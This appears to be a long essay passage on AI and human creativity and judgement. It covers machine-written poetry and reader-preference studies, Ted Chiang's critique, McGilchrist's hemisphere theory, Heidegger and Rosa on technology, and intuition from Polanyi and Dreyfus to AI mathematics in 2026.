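Suppose a woman writes a poem about clearing out her dead father's wardrobe, where his coat still smells of tobacco. Someone else asks a language model for a poem about grief, and it produces one that also has a coat in it. Readers can't tell which poem a person wrote.

If only the finished work matters, the model's poem may lack nothing. A critic could study its line breaks and images as closely as those in the daughter's poem, and might find them better.

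If expression matters, the model's poem lacks a bereaved person whose grief it expresses. Its line about a coat refers to no real coat, whereas the daughter's refers to one that hung in a particular wardrobe. Still, the reader's tears are real, and the model learned to write about grief from people who had buried their own fathers, so some of their feeling may reach the reader second-hand. Tolstoy would not have been persuaded, since he listed borrowing from earlier works among the ways of counterfeiting art. Collingwood would also have objected that nobody discovered what they felt by writing the model's poem, whereas the daughter may have sat down thinking she was sad and found out by the third verse that she was angry. Even a model with experiences would not have lost a father.

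The daughter also did something difficult with an ordinary vocabulary and a few evenings. The achievement behind the model's poem belongs to the engineers who built the model and perhaps to the poets whose work it learned from. Praising the poem as though someone had worked hard on each line would be like praising the pianist for the sound engineer's edits to the tape.

She also spent those evenings thinking about her father more carefully than she had for years. The model's poem doesn't take that away. She would lose it only if she asked for a poem instead of writing one. Because that loss would be in her life rather than in the poem, asking readers which of two poems is better can't detect it.

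### Chiang's argument from choices

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang offered a reason to think that the object would be worse as well. Chiang (2024), in *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art*, describes art as "something that results from making a lot of choices". The argument has four steps:

1. A writer makes a choice about almost every word, so a ten-thousand-word story takes something like ten thousand choices.
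2. Someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred.
3. The program has to fill in the rest, either by averaging what other writers have done or by imitating one of them.
4. The average is bland and the imitation is derivative, so neither is interesting art.

Chiang sees the small choices as part of the artist's work, not drudgery that an artist could hand over. Novelists often meet people who have a great idea for a book and offer to split the money with whoever writes it. He says such people think of writing sentences as a nuisance, when it is a fundamental part of telling a story in prose.

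The film director Bennett Miller is a hard case for this argument. Miller generated more than 100,000 pictures with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, and revised them repeatedly to arrive at 20 for an exhibition at the Gagosian gallery. Chiang accepts that someone who controls a program this finely can deserve to be called an artist, but he objects that companies have little reason to build tools for such people, because they sell large results for little effort. He may be right, but this turns a claim about what AI art can be into a forecast about products. Some writers have managed with existing products. In The Yale Review's *How LLMs Set My Fiction Free*, a novelist with seven published books, who had got stuck on another, describes how AI made writing fun again. AI seems to have restored this novelist's own activity as a writer.

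Chiang also considers photography, which at first seemed to leave the photographer little to decide. Only later did people discover how many choices it involved. He doubts that a text prompt leaves similar room for choice, but DALL-E 2 was only about two years old when he wrote, so he may have judged too soon. Counting choices is also an odd way to compare the two, because a photographer doesn't choose each leaf on a tree. The camera fills in thousands of details, much as an image generator does, but it takes them from the tree, while the generator takes them from other pictures of trees. The source of the details seems to explain the difference better than the number of choices does, and it is close to what Nozick meant by contact with reality.

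Found art is a bigger problem for Chiang's argument that art results from making many choices. In 1917 Marcel Duchamp bought a urinal, signed it "R. Mutt" and submitted it to an exhibition in New York as *Fountain*. He made perhaps half a dozen choices. Chiang could deny that *Fountain* is any good, but the number of choices doesn't determine quality, since a haiku takes few and a bad thousand-page novel takes many. A language model also selects every word of its story in turn, and if this isn't choosing, the reason must be that nobody means anything by it.

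Chiang argues separately that language requires an intention to communicate and that ChatGPT has none, so when it produces the words "I am happy to see you" it isn't telling anyone anything. During the 2024 Olympics, Google withdrew an advertisement in which a father had the company's Gemini model write his daughter's fan letter to an athlete. Nobody expects a child's fan letter to be well written, and it matters because the child means it. Chiang's argument about intention is stronger than the one about choices, but it concerns expression and leaves open how well a machine might write. Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, agreed that AI was writing poor poetry at the time but thought the reason was still a mystery, whereas Chiang thought the technology itself was the obstacle.

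### Blind comparisons

Chiang called the machine fiction of 2024 "terrible", but ordinary readers already liked machine poetry. That year the philosophers Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed 1,634 people ten poems each, half by a famous poet and half by ChatGPT 3.5 in the same poet's style. People identified the author correctly 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, 696 people scored ten poems on seven-point scales and rated ChatGPT's poems about one point higher for overall quality, though the human poets included Chaucer, Shakespeare and T. S. Eliot.

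Nine in ten participants in the first experiment read poetry a few times a year or less. Porter and Machery suspected that such readers liked the machine's poems because they were easy, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a computer's incoherence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis discusses the same experiments in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). The verdict in his title is compatible with the participants' preferences, since people who rarely read poetry may well enjoy a banal poem.

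Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, used more demanding judges. They recruited 28 writers, most of them from leading American creative writing programmes, to compete with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of passages, one human and one machine-made, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own passages.

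At first the models had only instructions and sample passages, and the writers strongly preferred the human work. Their odds of choosing the AI passage for quality were about an eighth of their odds of choosing the human one. General readers already leaned towards the AI. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. After that, the writers chose the AI passage for quality about 58 per cent of the time, and the general readers about 70 per cent. Software that had recognised 97 per cent of the earlier AI passages caught only 3 per cent of the new ones, partly because the clichés had gone. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a similar reversal but appears to describe the same 28 writers, so it isn't independent confirmation.

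The early result fits Chiang's prediction that a prompted model will be bland. The later one counts against his idea that imitation can't fix this, since trained readers preferred the model's imitations to those by human writers. But the human writers worked from twenty sample passages, while the model had trained on all the author's books. The humans were also not writing in their own voices, and 450 words leave little room for plot. The judges never compared the machine with the original authors, whose work they might have recognised. However, the models date from 2024 and are far weaker than those of December 2026, so the experiment probably understates what a machine can do now.

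Other blind tests have had similar results. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence asked readers of his blog to rate eight stories of about 350 words each. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that they preferred the AI's stories to those by award-winning authors. However, Holloway's *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings* mentions a study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published books, in which titles with signs of AI sold less than human ones. AI may be worse at writing a whole book than a page, or buyers may avoid books they suspect it wrote.

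### The same work under different names

Blind tests hide the maker. In labelling experiments, people read the same work but learn different things about who made it.

Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, initially found that mentioning AI had no meaningful effect on readers' ratings. But *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), by the same three researchers, found across 16 experiments with 27,491 people that readers rated writing lower when they believed an AI had written it or helped. The average drop was 6.2 per cent, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried to reduce the drop by making the AI seem more human and by presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably helped. Readers found the writing less authentic when they thought an AI was involved,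 which seemed to explain the lower ratings.

The result in *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) conflicts with this less than it seems to. Todasco and Cesare gave 254 people one of two very short stories, both by Claude, and named the author as Claude, as a human writer, or not at all. The labels made no reliable difference to the ratings. But the average was 4.72 out of 7 for the supposed human and 4.52 for the AI, a gap of about 4 per cent, which 254 people are too few to confirm. The labels did change how long readers thought the story had taken to write, about 148 minutes for the human and about 6 for the AI. Those who imagined more work enjoyed the story more, as Dutton would have expected.

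In *Bot or not*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University gave 1,498 adults a story written by either a human or ChatGPT. Readers thought the AI's story was better and more absorbing, but they rated either story higher when they believed a human had written it.

AI judges show a stronger form of the same bias. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, ran experiments with *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial incident in many different ways. Labels shifted people's verdicts towards the versions labelled as human by 13.7 percentage points, and AI models' verdicts by 34.3. The models presumably learned this bias from human writing. A preference for work labelled as human therefore does not prove that the judge has been moved by another person's experience.

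Outside experiments, art often has no label, and people guess whether a human or a machine made it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed a test in which Alexander showed 50 pictures, 26 of them by AI, to 11,123 readers of his blog. The median reader got 60 per cent right. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human if it was their favourite, and the figure was almost the same for AI pictures. Among readers with the lowest opinion of AI art, 37 per cent chose an AI picture as their favourite and believed a human had made it. Alexander had screened out pictures with obvious defects such as malformed hands, so everyday AI art may be easier to spot. The data also cannot show whether people infer a human maker from beauty or see more beauty once they assume a human maker.

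### What preferences can show

A blind test can refute the claim that no machine could write a page that trained readers admire, but not Tolstoy's view of art, because he thought that educated people often admired counterfeits.

These tests are limited evidence even about the work itself. The general readers in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their judgments of quality scored 0.08 before fine-tuning and 0.12 after it. A majority preference among readers who disagree this much may interest a publisher, but it is of little use to a critic. The participants were also paid to read short passages, whereas people often treasure a poem for how it affects them on the tenth reading or at a funeral.

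Labelling experiments keep the words the same and change only the stated maker, so they show that people care about who made a thing as well as the thing itself. They don't show why. Readers may value human authorship for its own sake, or they may take the label as a clue to quality, as diners do with the price of a wine. Only the first would be evidence of final value. People may also act differently from what they say. *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works* (Johnson, 2025) describes an experiment in which people said they preferred human stories, but most spent as much time and money on a story labelled as AI-written. And a drop of 6 per cent in the ratings of a stranger's story doesn't mean that the maker matters that little in every case, since the drop would probably be far larger for an apology.

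The people who loved an AI picture because they thought someone had painted it are like the novelist in Nozick's tank. Their pleasure is real, and it might be just as great if there were a painter, so we can't learn from how much they enjoy the picture whether contact with a painter has any value of its own. We would have to ask people who know the facts and then judge whether their reasons are good, because a majority could be prejudiced against machines, as Larry Page would say, or too easily pleased by them.

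Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers in their study, who learned that they had preferred AI passages. Many lost confidence in their own taste. They began to see the purpose of writing more in process and intention, and less in the quality of the result. This shift may be partly a reaction to losing to AI on quality. But until recently a person had worked on every good page, so writers had no need to decide whether they cared about that work or the result.

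### Whether machines would make art for themselves

People asked for all of this machine art and looked at it, but a civilisation of machines might not bother with art at all. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander separates pursuits that follow from almost any goal from those that don't. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would still study physics, because physics would help it make them. Alexander raises the possibility that art, by contrast, comes mostly from signalling drives. A poem would then be like a peacock's tail, an extravagant display of the poet's wit and spare time. Many copies of an AI with one shared goal would have nobody to impress. He thinks music looks like a spandrel, a by-product that evolution never selected for itself. Optimising an AI ruthlessly enough for a single goal might remove both the signalling drives and such by-products.

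Some people deny that art grew out of such drives. timboucher.ca's *Yes, AI makes “Art”* quotes the cartoonist Scott McCloud, who defined art as any human activity that doesn't grow out of the instincts for survival and reproduction. But a definition can't settle where an activity came from, and McCloud's excludes machines only because it specifies human activity. Humanists can also accept the signalling theory, because a drive that evolved to attract mates can leave someone absorbed in a drawing that nobody else will see, and the absorption may have final value whatever its origin. Without some such drive, though, machines might never start making art.

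A more promising argument is that hard optimisation may not remove by-products. Evolution optimises hard, and it left us with music. Removing a by-product helps only if it uses up resources and can be separated from the useful parts. Activity that isn't aimed at a goal may even help achieve it. The singer Ian Bostridge, in *Humanity’s sake*, repeats a remark by the pharmacologist James Black that people often achieve one thing while trying to do something else. If the same is true of machines, an AI that gave up everything playful would get worse at its own goal. This is easier to believe of an AI that does research than of one that runs a paperclip factory.

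Present systems don't start with only a goal either. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and the AI judges in Haverals's experiments had evidently absorbed human attitudes to art from it. Later systems might keep making art out of something like habit, but nobody knows how long the habit would last if machines kept retraining one another for efficiency.

New kinds of mind might also make new kinds of art. In Alexander's hopeful story, the machines' art means as little to us as James Joyce's *Ulysses* would to a caveman, but it is still art, and beautiful in its own way. It isn't obvious how we could tell whether something a machine made was art. Male bowerbirds build structures out of twigs and decorate them with blue petals and bottle tops, and people disagree about whether this is art even though biologists know that it attracts females. If machines kept making and reworking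 elaborate things that served none of their other aims, that would be some evidence that the things were art. Whether these things expressed anything would depend on whether the machines had experiences.

Alexander's comparison may also understate how far machines' art could be beyond our understanding. A Stone Age child who grew up in Dublin could probably have learned to read Joyce, because human brains have changed little since the Stone Age. But no upbringing would help us if the machines' art relied on senses or a memory that human brains lack. That art could be magnificent, and people who had given up making their own art would still get nothing from it.

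## Wholeness and the charge that machines see only parts

While teaching English literature at Oxford, before he became a psychiatrist, Iain McGilchrist noticed that explaining a poem could ruin it. He told the podcast The Great Simplification in 2026 that taking the meaning out of its context leaves you with "a handful of dust". He came to believe that music, friendship and religion are damaged in the same way when people treat them as sets of parts, and that AI will make this far more common.

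People who say machines see only parts use "wholeness" in two senses. One is grasping a situation as a whole. A nurse may notice that a patient who says he feels fine has stopped doing his crossword, and realise that something is wrong even though his chart readings haven't changed. The other is living as an undivided person, whose thoughts are bound up with a body, limits and ties to other people. The nurse has sore feet and an elderly mother, and she may have noticed the crossword because her mother does one too. A machine might grasp whole situations well without being a person in this second sense.

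### McGilchrist's argument

McGilchrist begins with a bird looking for food. It needs narrow attention to pick out a seed it already recognises from the grit, and broad attention to whatever might appear, so that it isn't eaten. He thinks the two halves of the brain evolved different ways of attending to meet these needs, and that humans inherited the division. In his account, the left hemisphere's narrow attention helps us get hold of things and use them, while the right hemisphere's broad attention lets us understand the whole. In *A Revolution in Thought*, a lecture he gave in Cambridge in 2024, he compares what the left hemisphere gives us to a map and what the right gives us to the country it shows. He doesn't object to maps as long as people don't mistake them for the world.

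We normally combine the two without noticing. But when people stop to describe the world, he argues, they need a consistent picture, and the map is much easier to put into words. Using it also gets results. Over time people rebuild their surroundings with straight lines, standard procedures and screens, until the world around them looks very like the map. In First Things' *Resist the Machine Apocalypse*, he compares modern culture to somebody who buys a radio, finds a couple of good channels and ends up listening to only one, though the radio itself hasn't changed. He believes that ancient Greece and Rome took the same course before they collapsed, and that the West has been following them since the Enlightenment.

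On this view, AI copies the habit and spreads it. It handles symbols that stand for experience and, he writes, has "no sense of the bigger picture". He describes people spending hours with automated systems on problems that a five-minute phone call used to settle, then reaching an employee trained to behave like a machine. As this becomes more common, people lose touch with what might have corrected them: the natural world, a shared culture, the body as something they live in, great art and the sacred.

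McGilchrist doesn't want to abolish AI. He thinks it could help with what he calls specific technical problems, such as reducing the pollution of the seas, finding less destructive ways of generating power and treating disease, but he wants it kept "as far as possible out of our daily lives". But an ocean is an extremely complicated whole, and a system that could help repair one would have to handle many connections at once.

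### What brain research supports

Many people know a cruder version of the theory, in which logical people are "left-brained" and creative people "right-brained". Nielsen, Zielinski and colleagues (2013), in *An Evaluation of the Left-Brain vs. Right-Brain Hypothesis*, tested it with resting brain scans of 1,011 people aged 7 to 29. They divided the grey matter into 7,266 small regions, measured how closely activity in pairs of regions on one side rose and fell together, and compared each pair with its mirror image on the other side. Twenty regions were hubs of lopsided connections, nine on the left and eleven on the right. If some people were left-brained, a person with one strongly left-sided connection would tend to have others throughout the left hemisphere. Instead, the lopsidedness of different connections varied together from person to person almost only when the connections shared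 a hub. On the right, 314 of the 329 pairs of connections that varied together shared one.

McGilchrist also rejects the cruder version. Prospect's *Iain McGilchrist and the battle over the left-brain, right-brain theory* (2022) quotes his view that popular psychology wrongly asks what each hemisphere does instead of how it does it. He says everyone uses both for nearly everything, but the two differ in their style of attention. Nielsen and colleagues did not test that. Their scans measured the strength of connections, not the information they carried, and the researchers had no record of how the people behaved. The hubs on the right partly fit McGilchrist's view, because they mostly belonged to networks that respond to outside events, such as the hawks the bird watches for. But several on the left belonged to a network that is active when people remember things or think about themselves,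 which is unlike the attention the bird uses to pick a seed out of grit.

McGilchrist's best evidence comes from brain damage. Some stroke patients ignore everything to their left, even the food on the left half of a plate, and *Hemispheric Asymmetry in TMS-Induced Effects on Spatial Attention* notes that this is more common and more severe after damage to the right hemisphere. Others deny that a paralysed arm is paralysed. In *Split Brain, Split Views* (Malik and McGilchrist, 2013), a published debate with the writer Kenan Malik, McGilchrist describes patients who insist that the arm belongs to "the bloke in the next bed". These patients still have a working left hemisphere, so he infers that the left hemisphere is a poor judge of reality on its own. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* suggests, more mildly, that the right hemisphere may be better at checking an explanation against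 the wider situation, and the left at making its details fit together.

So the hemispheres probably do attend differently, but it is much less clear that they produce two different experiences of the world. Two leading explanations of why patients ignore their left side are about how the brain directs attention in space, and neither involves poetry or the sacred. One is that the right hemisphere directs attention to both sides of space, while the left directs it only to the right. The other is that each hemisphere pulls attention towards the opposite side, and the left pulls harder.

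Corballis (2014) writes in *Left Brain, Right Brain* that McGilchrist's first book on the subject "goes far beyond the neurological facts". He cites an analysis in which asymmetries in the resting brain fell along four dimensions, for language, vision, internal thought and attention. A person's position on one dimension did not predict their position on the others. The asymmetries could still have a common evolutionary origin, but this result makes it harder to treat them as expressions of a single outlook.

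McGilchrist, in *Hemisphere Theory*, replies that people who call the subject debunked have not read the research, and notes that he cites about 5,500 papers in one book. He also quotes admiring specialists. One of them, Onur Güntürkün, who won Germany's leading science prize for work on the two sides of the brain, thinks that in thirty years McGilchrist's first book will be either the bible of neuroscience or forgotten. Such praise is a good reason to take his reading of the brain seriously, but it doesn't support his account of the fall of Rome, on which these specialists have no special authority.

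### From hemispheres to history

Malik, who took his first degree in neurobiology, objects mainly to McGilchrist's move from claims about brains to claims about culture. McGilchrist had written that the hemispheres are in "a sort of power struggle" that explains many aspects of the modern West. Malik answers that a hemisphere can't struggle for power or fail to know its own limits, because only a person can do such things. McGilchrist regards this as pedantry. When he says that the left hemisphere likes man-made things, he means that someone relying only on their left hemisphere would like them, and he adds that brains and cultures shape each other. But apart from a few patients, nobody relies only on the left hemisphere, so that description doesn't fit the managers and officials he blames. If he means only that they think in a narrow, mechanical way, Malik partly agrees, but that claim doesn't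 depend on evidence about the brain.

Malik (2013), in *Divided Brain Divided World*, relays a question from the physician and philosopher Raymond Tallis, who asked which hemisphere McGilchrist uses to observe the two hemispheres. McGilchrist replies that he uses both, as everybody does. This is a fair answer, but his critics can also say that they use both. When Malik presses him on whether brains change culture or culture changes brains, McGilchrist calls "which causes which?" a left-hemisphere question. He could dismiss almost any objection this way, even a good one.

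The historical evidence is also thin. McGilchrist relies on only three civilisations, and he describes the decline of Greece and Rome already knowing how they ended. In the Cambridge lecture, he also cites research in which five to eight times as many students crossed a threshold for psychological problems in 2007 as in 1938. Much else changed over those seventy years, so the figures can't establish narrow attention as the cause.

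### Whether AI sees only parts

McGilchrist's claim about AI is easier to test, because anyone can describe a situation to a machine and see how the machine interprets it. In 2012 Hector Levesque, Leora Morgenstern and Ernest Davis, the critic of ChatGPT's poetry, proposed a test of roughly this ability. If the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because "it" is too big, a reader knows that "it" is the trophy. If "it" is too small, "it" must be the suitcase. The reader has to picture the situation, because grammar doesn't determine which object is meant. In a 2016 contest, the best program got 58 per cent of such questions right. By 2019, language models were getting about 90 per cent.

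Language models improved largely because of how they use context. A model interprets each word using the words around it, so it treats "bank" differently beside "river" than beside "loan". AI agents also need context for the long programming jobs they now finish, because a change to one file can break something in another. The claim that AI has no sense of context is therefore false as a description of what it can do.

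Language models don't look much like McGilchrist's left hemisphere either. Dakota Digital Academy's *Rebalancing Our Brain* reports his warning that AI is "the left hemisphere on steroids". He thinks that hemisphere handles explicit rules well but misses humour and metaphor. Early chatbots were closer to the reverse, since they could write a passable sonnet and then get a long multiplication wrong. Like his patients, though, they confidently made things up when they didn't know the answer. Dakota Digital Academy also wonders whether the models contain a "digital gestalt", an implicit picture of the world that nobody wrote down as rules. That seems to describe them better than a system of explicit rules and categories does.

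Models do lack context that never reaches them. The patient's son might ask a chatbot about his father's medicines and not think to mention the untouched crossword, which the nurse would have seen. But this is a shortage of information, and a camera or a longer acquaintance with the family could reduce it.

By 2026 McGilchrist was emphasising a different claim. French distinguishes *savoir*, knowing a fact, from *connaître*, knowing something by experience. AI knows that Paris is the capital of France, he told The Great Simplification, but he knows Paris because he lived there for several years. He argued that AI can't have this second kind of knowledge because it has no body or emotions and will never be bereaved. Improvement wouldn't help, he added, just as a line that grows by billions of miles gets no nearer to infinity. The comparison assumes that the gap is infinite, which is what he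 needs to show. But he may well be right that no present system knows Paris as he does. If so, AI falls short at living as a person but may still grasp situations perfectly well. People would lose something only if they let a machine's account of Paris replace going there.

### What remains without the brain

VoegelinView's *Beyond the Scientific Revolution* regards the hemisphere theory as far more than a metaphor, but holds that even as a metaphor it would give people words for things that are hard to express. The value claim would also survive if every claim about the hemispheres turned out to be false. Seeing a wood as a place, rather than as so many cubic metres of timber, may be worth doing for its own sake, whichever neurons are involved.

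But McGilchrist also uses the stroke patients to argue that broad attention is the better guide to reality, and that people who prefer the map are therefore mistaken, rather than just different in taste. Without the brain evidence, he needs another reason to think they are mistaken. The best evidence might come from someone who has experienced both states, and Prospect suggests Charles Darwin. As a young man, Darwin loved poetry and music. In old age he found Shakespeare "so intolerably dull that it nauseated me", and described his mind as a machine for grinding general laws out of facts. He wished he had made a rule of reading some poetry and hearing some music every week.

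Darwin's regret is evidence that he had lost something good, though he was only one man. His case also counts against part of McGilchrist's theory. During the decades in which he stopped enjoying poetry, Darwin worked out how all living things are related, which meant grasping a very large whole. The ability to see wholes can therefore survive the loss of a taste for art, and defending that ability is not automatically the same as defending art.

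### Two arguments that need no neuroscience

The philosopher Martin Heidegger had a similar worry about timber, though he didn't base it on the brain. In "The Question Concerning Technology" (1954), he contrasted an old wooden bridge over the Rhine with a hydroelectric plant. The bridge leaves the river as it was, while the plant makes it a supplier of water pressure to produce electricity, which people store and distribute until somebody wants it. Heidegger thought the essence of modern technology was this way of seeing things, not the machines. Everything appears as stock to be ordered up, including people, and he noted that some already spoke of "human resources". He feared that we would forget that things could appear in any other way.

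AI fits this account uncomfortably well, because companies that train models treat letters, novels and family photographs as data, and the people who made them as a source of more data.

But Heidegger's argument treats very different things alike. He had joined the Nazi party in 1933, and in the 1949 lecture that he later developed into the essay, he said that mechanised farming was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in the death camps. A theory that treats those two as essentially the same won't help anyone choose between an AI that screens for cancer and an AI that runs a secret police force. It also overstates the loss, since an engineer who calculates the flow of the Rhine during the week can still swim in it on Sunday.

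The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa makes a version of this argument that is easier to apply. His book *The Uncontrollability of the World* (2018) opens with the example of snow. We can't order the first snowfall of winter, and snow that we put in the freezer turns to ice. Rosa thinks that modern societies try to make everything visible, reachable, manageable and useful, and that the more they succeed, the less the world moves people. He thinks people want what he calls resonance from the world, in which something touches us, we respond in our own way, and the exchange changes us. Nobody can guarantee that this will happen. You can buy a ticket for your favourite symphony and feel nothing. McGilchrist's essay in First Things ends with nearly the same thought, that we come fully alive only in "encountering the uncontrollable", and his claims about the brain's hemispheres add little to it.

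Rosa argues that resonance also requires the other side to be within reach and able to answer, since even a burst pipe is uncontrollable. This lets him distinguish between uses of AI, which Heidegger could not do. A translation program that lets a woman talk to her Korean son-in-law connects her with someone who may disagree with her. But a chatbot companion doesn't give her that kind of contact if she can edit or restart it whenever it annoys her, even if its replies are hard to predict.

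A machine with its own aims, which nobody could edit, might satisfy Rosa's conditions for resonance, since they don't mention a body. But McGilchrist insists that people must stay in control of machines. If both are right, a machine controlled enough to be safe is a poor partner for resonance, and we should use it as a tool and look for company elsewhere.

### Which limits matter

Religious writers have said more about living as an undivided person. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended workers in the industrial age. The encyclical belongs to a tradition that sees each person as a unity of body and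 soul, made for life with others, who keeps their full worth when weak or dependent. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican note on AI from January 2025, applied this view to intelligence, saying that people exercise it through their bodies and relationships as well as by completing tasks.

Pope Francis had given an example a few months earlier, writing that no algorithm could capture the nostalgia people feel when they remember using a fork to seal the edges of a pie they were helping their mother or grandmother make. A language model can describe the pie well, but the memory belongs to someone who once needed help as a child and may have outlived the person who gave it.

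If limits don't reduce a person's worth, people needn't fear losing it when machines outperform them, and a man with dementia matters as much as the doctor who treats him. Someone who doesn't believe in God could agree. But it doesn't follow that limits are good for us, or that anyone should keep a limit they could remove.

Nick Bostrom's "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005) attacks people who talk themselves into admiring what they can't escape. In the fable, a dragon that stands for ageing and death eats ten thousand people every day. Because nobody can stop it, some say that being eaten is part of what it means to be human. When engineers finally build a missile that kills it, the king realises that they could have begun years earlier. Disease shows most clearly why such admiration is a mistake. Catholic hospitals treat it, and McGilchrist, as a doctor, believes in treating it too,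 although he puts the quality of a life before its length. Nobody would infect a relative to bring a family together, even though illness sometimes has that effect.

A humanist therefore has to defend only the limits that some good depends on. One is that people can be in only one place at a time. Someone who spends an evening with you gives up everything else they could have done with it, whereas a machine that is talking to a million people at once gives up nothing to talk to you. Another is that people can let each other down. Trusting a friend involves relying on them for something they might fail to do. Neither limit requires anyone to be ill, poor or in pain.

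It is harder to say whether human life would lose something without death. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), Bernard Williams discussed a fictional woman who has been 42 for three hundred years and is so bored that she refuses to go on living. He concluded that an endless life would become unbearable. Her story is a good reason to want the option of dying, but a poor reason to accept death at 80. The value of an evening's company doesn't depend on early death either, since someone who lived for a thousand years could still spend each evening only once. A humanist can therefore welcome AI that cures diseases and lengthens lives, but still object if it leaves people with no reason to seek each other's company.

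## Intuition as an ability and as an experience

Intuition is judgement that people reach without explicit steps. The nurse, for example, may have been troubled by the untouched crossword before she could say why. The word covers both the ability to get the right answer and the experience of seeing for oneself that something is so. The two often occur together, but they don't have to.

Adding up the odd numbers in order gives 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, all of them squares. Anyone can keep confirming this with a calculator without learning why it happens. Dots can show why. Three dots placed around two sides of a single dot make a two-by-two square, and five more around two sides of that make a three-by-three square. After a few rounds, most people see that the pattern must go on forever. Seeing this doesn't make their answers more accurate, because the calculator's totals were already correct.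 People can also feel that they see something and be wrong. When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant gave the correct solution to a puzzle about a game show in 1990, thousands of readers, some of them professional mathematicians, wrote to tell her she was wrong.

Critics of AI used to argue mainly that machines could not have intuition as an ability. That argument has weakened considerably, and the strongest evidence against it is the mathematics that AI produced in 2026. The argument that people could lose the experience of intuition is much stronger.

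### The older case against machines

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but can't put into words. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). His example was that we can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to say how. Even when someone has worked out the rule behind a skill, knowing it may not help. A cyclist who starts to fall steers towards the fall, and Polanyi worked out how sharply she has to turn for a given speed and tilt. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright.

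The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used this point against AI. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described five stages of learning a skill. A novice driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine. A competent driver notices more than anyone could attend to, so picks a goal, such as getting there quickly, and concentrates on what bears on it. A proficient driver feels on a wet bend that the car is going too fast, then decides whether to brake or just ease off the accelerator. An expert slows down without having to decide how.

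On this account, experts have stopped using the rules rather than learned to follow them faster, so a computer that only follows rules can never become an expert. The brothers supported this with a small experiment in which the chess master Julio Kaplan added up numbers, spoken at about one a second, while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan held his own, although he could have had little attention left for working out moves.

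Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, was alarmed when people confided in ELIZA, a program he published in 1966 that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding, which a machine can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement. But he cared less about whether a computer could match a judge's verdicts than about whether it should give them, and he thought it should not, however good the verdicts were, because a machine has not lived a human life.

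### Learning from examples

Dreyfus's argument depends on a premise about people and also on the premise that a machine can have only the knowledge somebody has written down for it. The second premise was nearly true of AI in the 1970s, but it is false of neural networks, which learn by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until their outputs fit a set of examples. A network trained on enough faces can recognise a face without anybody having stated the rule for doing so.

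The board game Go was an early test, because strong players often say that a move simply looks right. DeepMind's program AlphaGo was trained on about 30 million positions from human games, then improved by playing against itself. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, in 2016, professionals at first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake. The program had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo also searched ahead, using what it had learned in training to choose which moves to explore. Polanyi's remark applies to the program too, since its engineers could not have written down what it had learned.

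Dreyfus anticipated some of this. In a 1992 edition of his book on the limits of computers, he accepted that networks could learn without rules but doubted that they would generalise as we do without our bodies and needs. He was partly right. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (March 2026), the art scholar Tanya Klowden and the mathematician Terence Tao describe systems that could answer a hard problem and also assert that all odd numbers are prime. They call such weaknesses "bizarre". But a system can make strange mistakes and still have the ability, just as a brilliant person can be bad at simple tasks.

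Weizenbaum's argument is more secure because it concerns what machines ought to do, so no improvement in their performance can refute it. For the same reason, it doesn't establish what they can do.

### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics is a severe test of the ability, because a proof is either valid or not and a computer can check it. Finding a proof is harder than checking one. Klowden and Tao describe a sense of "smell" that lets experienced mathematicians judge whether an argument is promising long before they have gone through the steps. If machines had nothing like this sense, they should have failed to solve hard open problems.

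In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that if you place n points on a sheet of paper, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only barely faster than n. The best arrangements anyone knew came from grids. In May 2026 an AI model at OpenAI disproved the conjecture by showing that in some arrangements the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n raised to a fixed power greater than 1. The model had to find arrangements that eighty years of human intuition had suggested did not exist. The result came early in what De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, call a "startling and dizzying" run of results.

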